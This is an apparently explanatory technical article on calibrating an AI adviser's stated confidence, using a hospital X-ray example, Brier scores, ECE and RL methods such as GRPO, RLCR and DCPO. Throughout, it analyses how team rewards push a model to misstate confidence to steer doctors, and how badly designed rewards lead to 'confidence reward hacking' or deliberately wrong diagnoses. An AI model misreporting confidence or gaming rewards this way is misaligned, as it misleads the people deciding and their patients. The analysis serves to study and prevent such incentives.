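# Training an AI model's stated confidence separately from team-performance rewards

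## Confidence reports, team rewards and the proposal to train them separately

In AI-advised decision making, a model recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. The recommendation often comes with a stated confidence, which is the model's reported probability that its answer is correct. Developers can train this number to be accurate, and they can train the system to help people make better decisions. These aims can conflict because a number that is too high or too low sometimes leads to better joint decisions than an accurate one. One proposal for resolving the conflict is to train the stated confidence for accuracy alone and use the results of the joint decisions to train a different part of the system.

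A hospital might use a model to read chest X-rays. For one patient, the model outputs a diagnosis of pneumonia, a stated confidence of 0.7 and a suggestion to check the image before acting. For an easier image, it might suggest accepting the diagnosis. The doctor accepts the diagnosis or checks the image, then decides on treatment. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) compares diagnostic advice of this kind to a laboratory test. The comparison works only if the 0.7 has a known meaning. If about seven in ten of the diagnoses with this figure turn out to be right, the doctor can weigh it against the patient's fever and history, as she would a test result.

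That proviso is calibration, which means that stated confidence matches the observed rate of correct answers. Let c be the stated confidence, and let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, write the condition as E[y | c = v] = v for every v between 0 and 1. For example, nine in ten of the answers given with a confidence of 0.9 should be correct.

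### The team reward and the parts of the adviser

One complete interaction, from the arrival of the X-ray to the doctor's final decision, is an episode. At its end the training process can attach a reward, and a team reward is one that depends on the result of the doctor and the model deciding together. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, give a simple version. A correct final decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs β. If the person works the case out alone instead of accepting the model's answer, she also pays λ in time and effort. Suppose she is right with probability h when she works alone, and takes the stated confidence at face value. Then she does best to accept whenever

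c ≥ h − λ/(1 + β).

With h = 0.9, β = 1 and λ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. At a confidence of 0.7, the doctor should check the image, which gives the team an expected reward of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for accepting the model's answer. If the model had reported 0.9 for the same image, she would have accepted its answer, and the team's expected reward would have been 0.2 lower than if she had checked.

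If a doctor follows this rule, an accurate report serves the team at least as well as any other. But people don't generally follow it. In experiments with hundreds of participants, Vodrahalli and colleagues found that showing more confidence than the advice warranted could improve people's final answers, though they concede that this can mislead.

Most of the model's computation happens in the backbone, the layers that several outputs share. In the hospital's system, the backbone turns the X-ray into an internal state, a long list of numbers that everything else takes as input. A confidence head is a small output layer that converts the internal state into the 0.7. It can be very small. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested a single linear layer that predicts from a language model's final internal state whether the answer is right. The guidance module is the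 part that learns from the team reward and advises the doctor when to rely on the model. Its output here is "accept" or "check".

### The Brier score

The confidence head needs a score of its own, one that the training process can compute from a single case. The usual choice is the Brier score, the squared gap (c − y)² between report and outcome, where lower is better. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score is

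p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The term p(1 − p) reflects how uncertain the case is and doesn't depend on c. The report affects only (c − p)², which is zero when c equals p. At p = 0.7, a report of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.21. Reports of 0.9 and 0.5 both have an average penalty of 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, because overstatement and understatement are penalized equally. Moving from 0.70 to 0.72 adds only 0.0004, so a small overstatement is barely penalized, which matters once another reward also influences the report.

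(What p means takes some care. The patient either has pneumonia or does not, so the diagnosis is already right or wrong. The probability is relative to the information the model can extract from the image.)

The score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a scheme that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they expected. His example had ten forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A constant forecast of 0.3 scored 0.42, and a constant 0.2 scored 0.44. These scores are twice what the formula above gives, because Brier added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain. The formula gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the constant 0.3, and a further 0.1² for the constant 0.2, making 0.22.

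Statisticians now call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper, but it would not be without the squaring. If the hospital penalized the model by the plain gap |c − y| instead, the expected penalty at p = 0.7 would be 0.7(1 − c) + 0.3c, or 0.7 − 0.4c, which falls as c rises. The expected penalty would be 0.42 for a report of 0.7 and only 0.30 for a report of 1, so training on the plain gap would push the head towards certainty on every case where it was more likely right than wrong. Gneiting and Raftery likewise point out that the linear score, which rewards a forecaster with the probability she gave to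 whatever happened, is improper despite its intuitive appeal.

### Calibration and resolution

Nobody can observe p for one patient, so evaluators check calibration over many cases. The common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators sort the reports by confidence into bins (Damani and colleagues use ten) and find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. Suppose the X-ray model reports 0.9 on 100 images and gets 70 right, and reports 0.6 on another 100 and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1.

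ECE can mislead because it can fall while a model's confidence reports stay the same. If a model reports 0.95 on everything and its accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.90, its ECE falls from 0.25 to 0.05. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn of this effect during training in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, and they add a second measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

A more basic limitation is that ECE does not measure resolution, which is how well the reports separate answers that are likely right from answers that are likely wrong. Suppose half the hospital's images are clear and half are blurred, and the model diagnoses 90% of the clear ones and 50% of the blurred ones correctly. If it reports 0.9 on the clear images and 0.5 on the blurred ones, it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. Its ECE is also zero if it reports 0.7 on every image, because 70%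 of all its diagnoses are correct, but those reports don't help the doctor decide which images to check.

The Brier score does register the difference. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split it into three terms, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives an easy way to understand them. Replace every report with the share of correct answers among the cases that received it. The amount by which the score improves is the calibration term (Murphy's word is reliability, and zero is best). The amount by which these corrected reports beat a constant report of the overall accuracy is the resolution. The cost of that constant report is the uncertainty. Then

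Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty.

For the hospital's images, the uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The resolution of reports that distinguish the two kinds of image is ½(0.9 − 0.7)² + ½(0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.04.

| Report on clear / blurred images | ECE | Calibration term | Resolution | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 / 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
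| 1.0 / 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

The reports in the last row are all 0.1 too high, but they still score better than the uniform 0.7. They are also easier to correct, since anyone with enough past cases can map 1.0 back to 0.9 and 0.6 back to 0.5, whereas no relabelling of a constant 0.7 can separate the clear images from the blurred ones. Real models report many different values, so evaluators have to bin them. Siegert notes that the three terms then need not add up exactly to the original score, because reports vary within each bin.

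In practice, a confidence method can be good at separation and poor at calibration, or the reverse. Damani and colleagues trained a language model on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers depend on facts from several paragraphs, and compared ways of obtaining its confidence. The model answered 63% of the questions correctly. They measured separation by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The average probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer had the best AUROC of the methods tested, 0.72, but a poor ECE of 0.36. The linear confidence head had an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.55. Its Brier score was 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.63 × 0.37, or about 0.23, that a constant report of 0.63 would have scored. The head had learned little beyond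 the model's overall accuracy on those questions, which can't be seen from its ECE alone.

### Which signal trains which part

The proposal gives each output its own training signal. The backbone processes the X-ray to produce a diagnosis, which is trained on whether it was correct. A confidence head reads from the backbone and produces the stated confidence, which is trained only on the Brier score. A guidance module takes the diagnosis and stated confidence and outputs "accept" or "check", which is trained on the team reward. Wherever the guidance module reads from the rest of the network, the designers place a stop-gradient, an instruction that prevents a training signal from changing the parameters behind that point. In the strict form of the design, the team reward changes no parameters outside the guidance module.

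Suppose the hospital's doctors put too little trust in reports of 0.85 and waste time checking images they could safely accept. Under a single shared reward, training might fix this by raising the reported 0.85 to 0.95. Under the proposal, the report stays at 0.85 and the guidance module learns to add the recommendation "accept". The doctor sees a recommendation labelled as such, next to a number she can still use for other purposes, such as explaining the risk to the patient. It is an open question whether a recommendation would bring all the benefit of an inflated number. The experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues do not answer it, because they altered only the displayed confidence.

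The diagnosis needs its own correctness signal because of the term p(1 − p). With accurate confidence reports, a diagnosis that is right 70% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.21, while one that is certainly wrong, reported at confidence 0, has no penalty. A model trained on the Brier score alone could therefore do best by naming an obviously wrong disease with zero confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and Motani, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and shows that it can arise on practical datasets when the reward is badly designed. *CALIBER* (2026), a method for training confidence estimates before and after a model reasons, keeps a correctness reward for the same reason.

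When one reward covers both outputs, adding 1 for a correct answer fixes the incentive. The expected total under an accurate report becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, and Damani and colleagues prove the general result. This fix depends on the Brier score being bounded. With the logarithmic score, which is also proper but unbounded, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct has an expected total of about 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an answer that is certain to be wrong gets 0. Boundedness matters less under the proposal, provided the confidence score cannot alter the diagnosis.

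Parts of the design already exist. Ma and colleagues reward a language model's reasoning and its confidence report separately, and Fan and colleagues train the reported value by direct regression and the answer by reinforcement learning. In both studies, every signal comes from whether answers were correct, and no person takes part. The results therefore support separate scoring, but neither study tests whether it keeps a team reward from influencing the report. Fan and colleagues also note that their two signals "share parameters but no credit", which is a weaker separation than the strict form above.

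OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a more loosely related method, in which a model produces a second output, separate from its main answer, admitting any instructions it broke. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, a separate judge scores this output for accuracy, whether or not the model broke any instructions. OpenAI describes the work as an early proof of concept.

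Leakage is any influence of the team reward on stated confidence that the design was meant to exclude. It can occur through shared rewards, shared weights, the inputs to the confidence head, the labels used to score that head, or the choice of which trained model to keep.

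## How a team reward distorts a confidence report

The most direct way to train an adviser for both accuracy and teamwork is to add the two scores together. For one X-ray, let p again be the probability that the diagnosis is right and c the stated confidence. Let V(c) be the expected team reward when the doctor sees c, and let w be the weight that the developers give it. The p(1 − p) term of the Brier score doesn't depend on c, so training chooses c to maximize

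−(c − p)² + wV(c).

At the maximum the slope is zero, so −2(c − p) + wV′(c) = 0, which gives

c = p + wV′(c)/2.

V′(c) is the marginal team benefit, the rate at which the expected team reward changes as stated confidence rises. If p = 0.7, w = 0.5 and the marginal team benefit is 0.4, the best report is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4/2 = 0.80. If it is −0.4 instead, the best report is 0.60.

A smaller weight w on the team reward reduces the distortion but doesn't eliminate it, because the Brier score barely penalizes a small step away from an accurate report. The team reward increases at its full rate even for that small step. Halving w to 0.25 halves the overstatement to 0.05 and cuts its Brier penalty from 0.01 to 0.0025.

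Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, analysed the same problem for experts who care what a decision maker does with their forecast. Ordinary scoring rules usually give such experts an incentive to misreport. His remedy is a compensation rule, a payment that combines with the expert's own stake to produce a proper score. For the hospital, the simplest version would be the Brier score minus wV(c), which would cancel the team reward the developers had added and require them to know V exactly.

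### A doctor with a threshold

Suppose a junior doctor accepts the model's diagnosis only when its stated confidence is 0.75 or above. On a certain kind of image, she is right 60% of the time on her own and the model is right 70% of the time. The team reward is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, with no deduction for checking. If the model reports 0.70, she decides on her own and the team is right 60% of the time. If it reports 0.75, she accepts its diagnosis and the team is right 70% of the time. Overstating its confidence worsens the model's expected Brier score by 0.05² = 0.0025 but raises team accuracy by 0.10, so it increases the total reward whenever the team reward's weight relative to the Brier score is above 0.025.

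At a weight of 0.5, the same comparison favours a report of 0.75 for every case with p between about 0.63 and 0.75. If those cases are spread evenly over that range, about 69% of the diagnoses are right, so the report is only about six percentage points too high on average. The loss of resolution is harder to repair than this average error, because a doctor who sees 0.75 can't tell a 0.63 case from a 0.75 case.

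Understating confidence raises the model's total reward when the doctor is too willing to accept its answers. If she accepts any answer reported at 0.5 or higher, and the model is right 52% of the time on some image, lowering the report from 0.52 to 0.49 reduces the expected confidence score by 0.0009 but raises the expected team reward by 0.08. Misreporting raises the total in these cases only because her threshold differs from her own accuracy of 0.60, which is the best threshold when checking carries no penalty.

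### Estimating the marginal team benefit

For a single doctor with a fixed threshold, V is a step, and its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Across many doctors with different thresholds it becomes a smooth curve. Let F(c) be the share who accept at stated confidence c, and let h be their accuracy when they work alone. Then

V(c) = h + (p − h)F(c), and V′(c) = (p − h)F′(c).

If acceptance rises steadily from 30% at a report of 0.70 to 70% at 0.80, F′ is 4. With p − h = 0.1, the marginal team benefit is 0.4, the value in the first calculation above. Developers can estimate both factors by showing randomly chosen doctors slightly different confidence figures for past cases with known outcomes and recording how often the doctors accept.

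The formula assumes that the stated confidence affects only whether people accept, but it can also affect how hard they work. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to AI predictions but put in less effort when a prediction was confident. If h falls as c rises, the marginal team benefit gains a negative term, (1 − F(c))h′(c). Agarwal and colleagues predict team performance from a few measured summaries of behaviour instead of modelling such effects one by one. Their predictions were accurate for ways of dividing the work that they had not used in the estimation.

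The alternative is to fit an explicit model of how people take advice and calculate the slope from it. Vodrahalli and colleagues did this for the experiments on overstated confidence.

### Altering the displayed confidence

Their four tasks each had two possible answers. Participants named the period of a painting, named the US city in a photograph, looked for sarcasm in Reddit posts or judged a person's income level from census data. Between 49 and 79 US crowdworkers did each task, giving nearly 7,900 responses. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice marked on the same slider, and could then move their answer. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants who had worked without help. It was right about 80% of the time, which participants knew, and was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074. Participants weren't told during the session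 which answers were right.

People changed their response in only about half of the cases, so the behaviour model has two stages, each a small neural network. An activation network estimates the probability that a person changes her response, and an integration network estimates how far she moves it if she does. Both use her first response, the advice, and details such as her age and her opinion of AI. On held-out participants, the activation network's AUROC was above 0.81, and the integration network explained 73% of the variation in how far people moved their responses.

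Vodrahalli and colleagues then looked for a better display. They converted the confidence in the recommended answer to log-odds, L = ln(c/(1 − c)), and replaced L with αL + β. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves the confidence unchanged. The constant β sets a floor on the displayed confidence, which is 0.73 when β = 1. The recommended answer never changes. They held the behaviour model fixed and adjusted α and β to make its predicted final responses as accurate as possible, which amounts to following an estimate of the marginal team benefit. The fitted β was large, so even low-confidence recommendations were displayed with fairly high confidence.

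The simulation predicted a gain of 1.9 percentage points in final accuracy. To test this, the researchers recruited 50 new US participants per task and randomly showed each the original or the altered display. Accuracy and confidence in the correct answer improved on nearly all the tasks. They also tried the same alteration on UK participants, 50 for each of two tasks. Final accuracy was 8.5 points higher on paintings and 1.7 points higher on cities. The accuracy gain was statistically significant for the US and UK data combined (p = 0.009).

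A smaller test, with 100 people and only the paintings, gave a more troubling result. One group saw the same near-maximal confidence on every painting. That group's accuracy rose by 29.1 points after adjustment for participants' first responses, compared with 28.5 for the fitted display and 19.0 for the original advice. With about 25 people in each group, the difference between 29.1 and 28.5 is not meaningful. But a display with no resolution did as well as the fitted one, so a reward for team accuracy would have provided no incentive to keep the confidence figures informative.

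The gains also depended on how much more accurate the advice was than the people receiving it. On paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time, while people were right 64% of the time before seeing it. On cities, the figures were 87% and 71%. The gaps were only five percentage points for sarcasm and eight for income, and the improvements there were smaller, as expected from the factor p − h. In these conditions, most things that made participants rely more on the advice would have helped them. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the advice was generally better than the participants and that they tested no experts, and they say the method is not ready for practical use.

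Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, followed up with a correction taken from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities. If people treat a stated 90% as 80%, the display should show 90% when the true figure is 80%. They tested it with 150 crowdworkers using rain forecasts and 175 judging loan applications. People's actions tracked the corrected forecasts more closely than forecasts that were only calibrated, while calibration alone made little difference. Ratings of trust did not change. But the study mainly measured the correlation between forecasts and actions, which isn't a measure of whether the actions turned out better.

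### When miscalibrated confidence makes decisions worse

In two randomized online experiments, inaccurate confidence had the opposite effect. Participants decided whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People working alone averaged 65%. The AI's stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group, and individual figures varied by up to 15 points around the average. Each participant did ten practice tasks, answered questions about trust, and then did 30 more without feedback.

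In the first experiment, the practice tasks gave no feedback, and participants had trouble noticing that the AI's confidence was miscalibrated. Overstated confidence led them to accept more wrong advice, and understated confidence led them to reject more correct advice. Both groups improved less than the group shown calibrated confidence.

In the second experiment, the researchers told participants beforehand whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave feedback during practice. Most participants now recognized miscalibration, but they overreacted. With the overconfident AI, the measured rate of rejecting correct advice rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy improved by 12.5% with calibrated confidence, 8.0% with overstated confidence and 7.0% with understated confidence. Participants also lost trust in the AI's answers, even though the answers were equally accurate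 in every group.

These results are compatible with those of Vodrahalli and colleagues. The AI was only about five points better than the people it advised, so relying on it more could help less. Raising every report by about ten points also encouraged people to accept the AI's advice on photographs where they were the better judge and the marginal team benefit was therefore negative. The tasks and displays also differed in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but not proven.

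### What happens when people learn

Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that people's response to the advice stays the same, but *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) measured how it changes. In each of 50 trials, 200 participants saw an AI's stated confidence, judged whether the AI was right, and immediately found out whether it was. Between the first ten trials and the last ten, participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with an overconfident AI and from 62% to 86% with a calibrated one. When higher stated confidence meant less reliable answers, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. People can therefore correct for consistent overconfidence more easily than for confidence that ranks answers in the wrong order.

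Li and Steyvers model how a participant interprets a confidence report with the formula ln(v/(1 − v)) = b + s ln(c/(1 − c)), where c is the reported confidence, v is the accuracy she infers, b is her general trust and s is her sensitivity to c. At the average starting values, b = 0.60 and s = 0.69, she would take a report of 0.70 to mean about 0.77. Feedback shifted both b and s towards values that matched the AI's real accuracy. An estimate of the marginal team benefit based on new users can therefore soon be out of date.

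If doctors learn to discount the model's reports, overstating can stop benefiting the team while the incentive to overstate remains. Suppose the model reports 0.80 when p is 0.7, as in the first calculation, and doctors learn to subtract 0.1. Acceptance at 0.80 falls back to 30%, the same as for a report of 0.70 before doctors adjusted, so the team gains nothing from the inaccurate report. But acceptance still rises at the same rate with reported confidence, so the marginal team benefit is still 0.4 and the best report is still 0.80. If the model reported 0.70 again, doctors would read it as 0.60 and accept even less often.

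How quickly a hospital would reach this point depends on feedback. Li and Steyvers gave feedback after every trial, and their AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of cases correctly. Doctors often find out late, or never, whether an answer was right. In the meantime, an inflated report may also affect their confidence in themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) suggests that people's self-confidence moves towards the AI's stated confidence. Someone who is already overconfident, but less so than the AI, would then judge her own reliability less accurately.

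### The case for the team and the case for the number

The argument for optimizing the joint result starts from the adviser's purpose, which is to help people make better decisions. In the junior doctor's case, ten more patients in every hundred get a wrong diagnosis when the adviser accurately reports 0.70 than when it reports 0.75. A developer who knows this needs a good reason to insist on the accurate report.

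Bansal and colleagues make the general case for training on team performance. They trained classifiers to maximize the expected team reward, using six datasets, two types of model and a simulated person. In the main experiments, she accepts the classifier's answer when its confidence is 0.75 or above. Otherwise she solves the case herself, which always gives the right answer but subtracts 0.5 from the team reward. The trained classifiers lost accuracy on cases she would solve herself anyway and usually made more high-confidence predictions. Their expected team reward rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but the reward calculated from actual outcomes fell in 9. An exhaustive search on simplified data produced the same mismatch between expected and actual reward, so poor optimization can't be the whole explanation.

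Part of the problem may be how the objective uses confidence. For accepted advice, it is linear in the probability the classifier assigned to the true answer. A linear score is improper, meaning that reporting the true probability doesn't always maximize the expected score. Suppose a recommendation is right 80% of the time, and a correct one scores 1 while an error scores −1. Accepting it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, whatever confidence the classifier reports. But the objective averages 0.36 if the classifier reports 0.8 and 0.6 if it reports 1. Training can therefore raise the expected team reward by making the classifier exaggerate its confidence, without improving any decisions.

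One argument for reporting an accurate number is that different people read it. Suppose a senior doctor also accepts at 0.75 but is right 80% of the time alone. The overstatement that raises the junior doctor's accuracy by ten points lowers the senior doctor's by ten. No single inflated figure works for both, and the right amount of inflation changes when the stakes change or the doctors gain experience. An accurate 0.70 remains usable in all these situations, even by people the developers never studied. Inflation also steers the doctor without her knowledge, which is harder to defend when she is responsible for the decision.

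Some methods help the team without making the AI's confidence report false. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) focuses on alignment, which means that when the AI's confidence and the person's own confidence in an outcome both rise, that outcome should not become less likely. A calibrated report can lack alignment, and a sensible person may then be unable to use it to make the best decisions. Calibrating the report separately for each level of the person's own confidence, a form of multicalibration, is enough to ensure alignment.

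In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the idea on 703 people with a card-guessing game. Three groups had the same calibrated AI but different degrees of alignment. After a poor first guess, people in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 points more likely to end on the best guess. Multicalibrating the AI's confidence for the worst-aligned group gained only about two points. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows theoretically that perfect alignment makes the best decision policy easier to learn.

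Developers can also help people judge their own reliability more accurately, without changing the AI's confidence. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this approach. Team performance improved and people rejected correct advice less often, though they accepted wrong advice as often as before. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that people under-respond to AI mainly because they overrate their own information, and less because they underrate the AI.

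Separate training is meant to allow this kind of help without changing the reported confidence. In the junior doctor's case, the confidence head reports 0.70 and the guidance module adds "accept". If she follows that advice, the team gains the same ten points as it would from an inflated report, without worsening the Brier score. The senior doctor can see the same 0.70 with the advice "check".

If the junior doctor follows "accept" only half the time, however, separation recovers only five of the ten points. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy in their fact-checking task let the AI alone decide cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, with the AI's prediction fully disclosed. That policy improves the result by changing who decides, without misstating the prediction. A hospital that requires a doctor to make every final decision can't use it, so the benefit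 there depends on how often doctors follow the guidance.

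## Rewards for whole episodes and rewards for separate parts of the output

The strict form of the proposal assumes that the confidence head and the guidance module are separate parts of a network. A language model usually has no such parts and writes the diagnosis, the stated confidence and the advice to the doctor as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). Whether the team reward trains the stated confidence then depends on how the training algorithm divides the reward among the tokens.

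### One advantage for the whole episode

A common algorithm for training these models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model produces a group of responses to the same question, and each response i receives one reward rᵢ. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m)/σ,

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every token of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a cap on how far one update can go. Fan and colleagues point out that in standard GRPO all the tokens of a response share the same advantage. The formula has no way of recording which token earned the reward.

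Suppose the hospital's model runs four episodes on one X-ray and correctly diagnoses pneumonia each time. In two episodes it reports a confidence of 0.9, and the junior doctor accepts the diagnosis. In the other two it reports 0.7, so she decides for herself and wrongly rules pneumonia out. The team rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes "0.9" more likely and "0.7" less likely. The diagnosis is the same in all four episodes, so the updates to it cancel out.

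Now suppose that only 70% of the model's diagnoses are right on images that look to it like this one, so the accurate report is 0.7. In some groups the diagnosis will be wrong, and accepting it will lower the team's reward. But the junior doctor is right only 60% of the time on her own. The team's reward therefore averages 0.7 when the model reports 0.9 and she accepts the diagnosis, but 0.6 when it reports 0.7 and she relies on her own judgment. Training favors 0.9 because of how she responds to it, so more data will not remove the preference.

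Scoring the reports alone favours 0.7 on average, since its expected Brier penalty is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for 0.9. When the diagnosis is right, though, the penalty is 0.09 for "0.7" and 0.01 for "0.9", so "0.9" does better than the group's mean by 0.04. When the diagnosis is wrong, the penalties are 0.49 and 0.81, so "0.9" does worse than the mean by 0.16. Over many images, the average advantage of "0.9" over the group's mean is 0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.16 = −0.02.

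GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo this. In both groups it rescales the advantages to +1 and −1, so the large penalty for a confident error counts no more than the small gain for a confident success. The average for "0.9" becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training pushes the model towards overconfidence even though the score is proper. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) describes overconfidence caused by GRPO when outcomes are uncertain. Damani and colleagues train without the division, as do Tan and colleagues.

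A reward for correct answers alone does not push the stated confidence up or down, because the diagnosis is already fixed when the model writes the figure. High and low figures that follow the same text earn the same advantage on average. Yet training on correctness does raise a model's confidence in another sense. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with plain GRPO. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a US school competition, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

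Those two values match the listed results for confidence calculated from the model's token probabilities. When the model stated its confidence as a number, the same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363, while accuracy rose by 11 percentage points. Plain GRPO clearly made the model commit more strongly to particular responses, but the evidence that it inflated the model's stated confidence is weaker.

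### Adding a Brier term to the same reward

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence figure. The whole response gets one reward,

R = y − (c − y)².

On the researchers' version of HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.37 with a correctness reward to 0.03 with RLCR, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. On mathematics, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy. On six datasets that the HotpotQA model had not trained on, average ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still high. The written analysis accounts for only part of the improvement, since ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09 when the researchers told the trained model to skip it.

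Lee and Lee (2026) found a larger loss of accuracy in *RL-ARC*, which compared RLCR with correctness-only training on mathematics, using three models. RLCR lowered ECE on all three, but accuracy fell by 2.0 points on one Qwen model, 0.6 on another and 7.4 on a Llama model. Their own method also uses a single reward, and its losses were smaller, at 0.3, 0.5 and 2.8 points. Combining the rewards therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy as much as RLCR did in their tests.

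RL-ARC also shows how an added reward term can shift the stated confidence. The model states a second confidence, r, for its reasoning. The reward loses a multiple of (c − r)² when the answer is right and a multiple of r² when it is wrong. If both multiples are 1 and the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the highest expected reward comes from c = 0.58, with r at about 0.41. This understatement may help correct an initially overconfident model, but an accurate report no longer earns the highest expected reward.

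A team reward added to RLCR would be another term of this kind. With weight w, it would move the best report from p to p + wV′(c)/2, as calculated earlier. Because the advantage is shared, the team reward would also train the diagnosis and the reasoning.

### When a wrong answer earns more

Adding a reward for correct answers doesn't always remove the incentive to give an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. Tan and colleagues work out when it does. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A reward is safe over the whole range of confidence if and only if

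f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0 for every c between 0 and 1, and f(0) ≥ g(0).

The equality makes an accurate report optimal. It follows from setting the slope of the expected reward, pf′(c) + (1 − p)g′(c), to zero at c = p. Because of the sign, more confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one. The last condition, f(0) ≥ g(0), requires a right answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence. According to Tan and colleagues, the margin between the two rewards comes from *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that use tools.

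Suppose the Brier term has weight k, so that f(c) = 1 − k(1 − c)² and g(c) = −kc². Then f(0) = 1 − k and g(0) = 0, so the reward is safe only if k is at most 1. RLCR uses k = 1. With k = 2, an answer reported with accurate confidence has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1). A diagnosis with a 40% chance of being right earns −0.08 on average, while an obviously wrong disease reported at confidence 0 earns 0. The wrong disease earns more than any diagnosis with less than a 50% chance of being right. Developers who raised the Brier term's weight to counteract a team reward would have this problem unless they also raised the reward for correct answers.

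Tan and colleagues tested this on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. On modified HotpotQA questions, training with k = 2 gave 53% accuracy on the easy ones, compared with 63% for a correctness reward, and 10% on the hard ones, compared with 21%. The relative loss was larger on hard questions, as the theory predicts, because giving up yields more reward than trying when the chance of success is low. Accuracy fell almost to zero on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but barely changed on BigMath, another mathematics set. In some runs with unsafe rewards, the model ended up answering "Unknown" with confidence 0.

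With k = 1, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training. Most of the other safe rewards did about as well, but one reached only 33% on the easy DeepMath-103K problems, where a correctness reward reached 53%. Meeting the conditions removes the incentive to answer wrongly, but doesn't guarantee that training will go well.

A team reward can create another incentive to give a deliberately wrong answer, which these conditions don't cover because it depends on the doctor as well as on the answer. Suppose a doctor is right 90% of the time alone but accepts any plausible diagnosis. On an image where the model has only a 30% chance of being right, an honest answer earns an average of 0.09 from RLCR's reward and 0.3w from the team reward. An absurd diagnosis at confidence 0 earns nothing from RLCR's reward, but the doctor ignores it and decides for herself, so it earns an average of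 0.9w from the team reward. The absurd diagnosis therefore earns more whenever w exceeds 0.15. If the team reward trains only the guidance, the model doesn't have this incentive to spoil its diagnosis, and it can use the guidance to tell the doctor to check.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the report

Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), divides the response in two. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The answer part has the reward y, and the confidence part has the reward

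−|c − t|, with t = uy + (1 − u)a.

Here a is the share of right answers in the group, and u sets how much weight the answer's own outcome gets. Ma and colleagues include the group's share because a single outcome is always 0 or 1, so it is a noisier estimate of a probability than the average of eight attempts.

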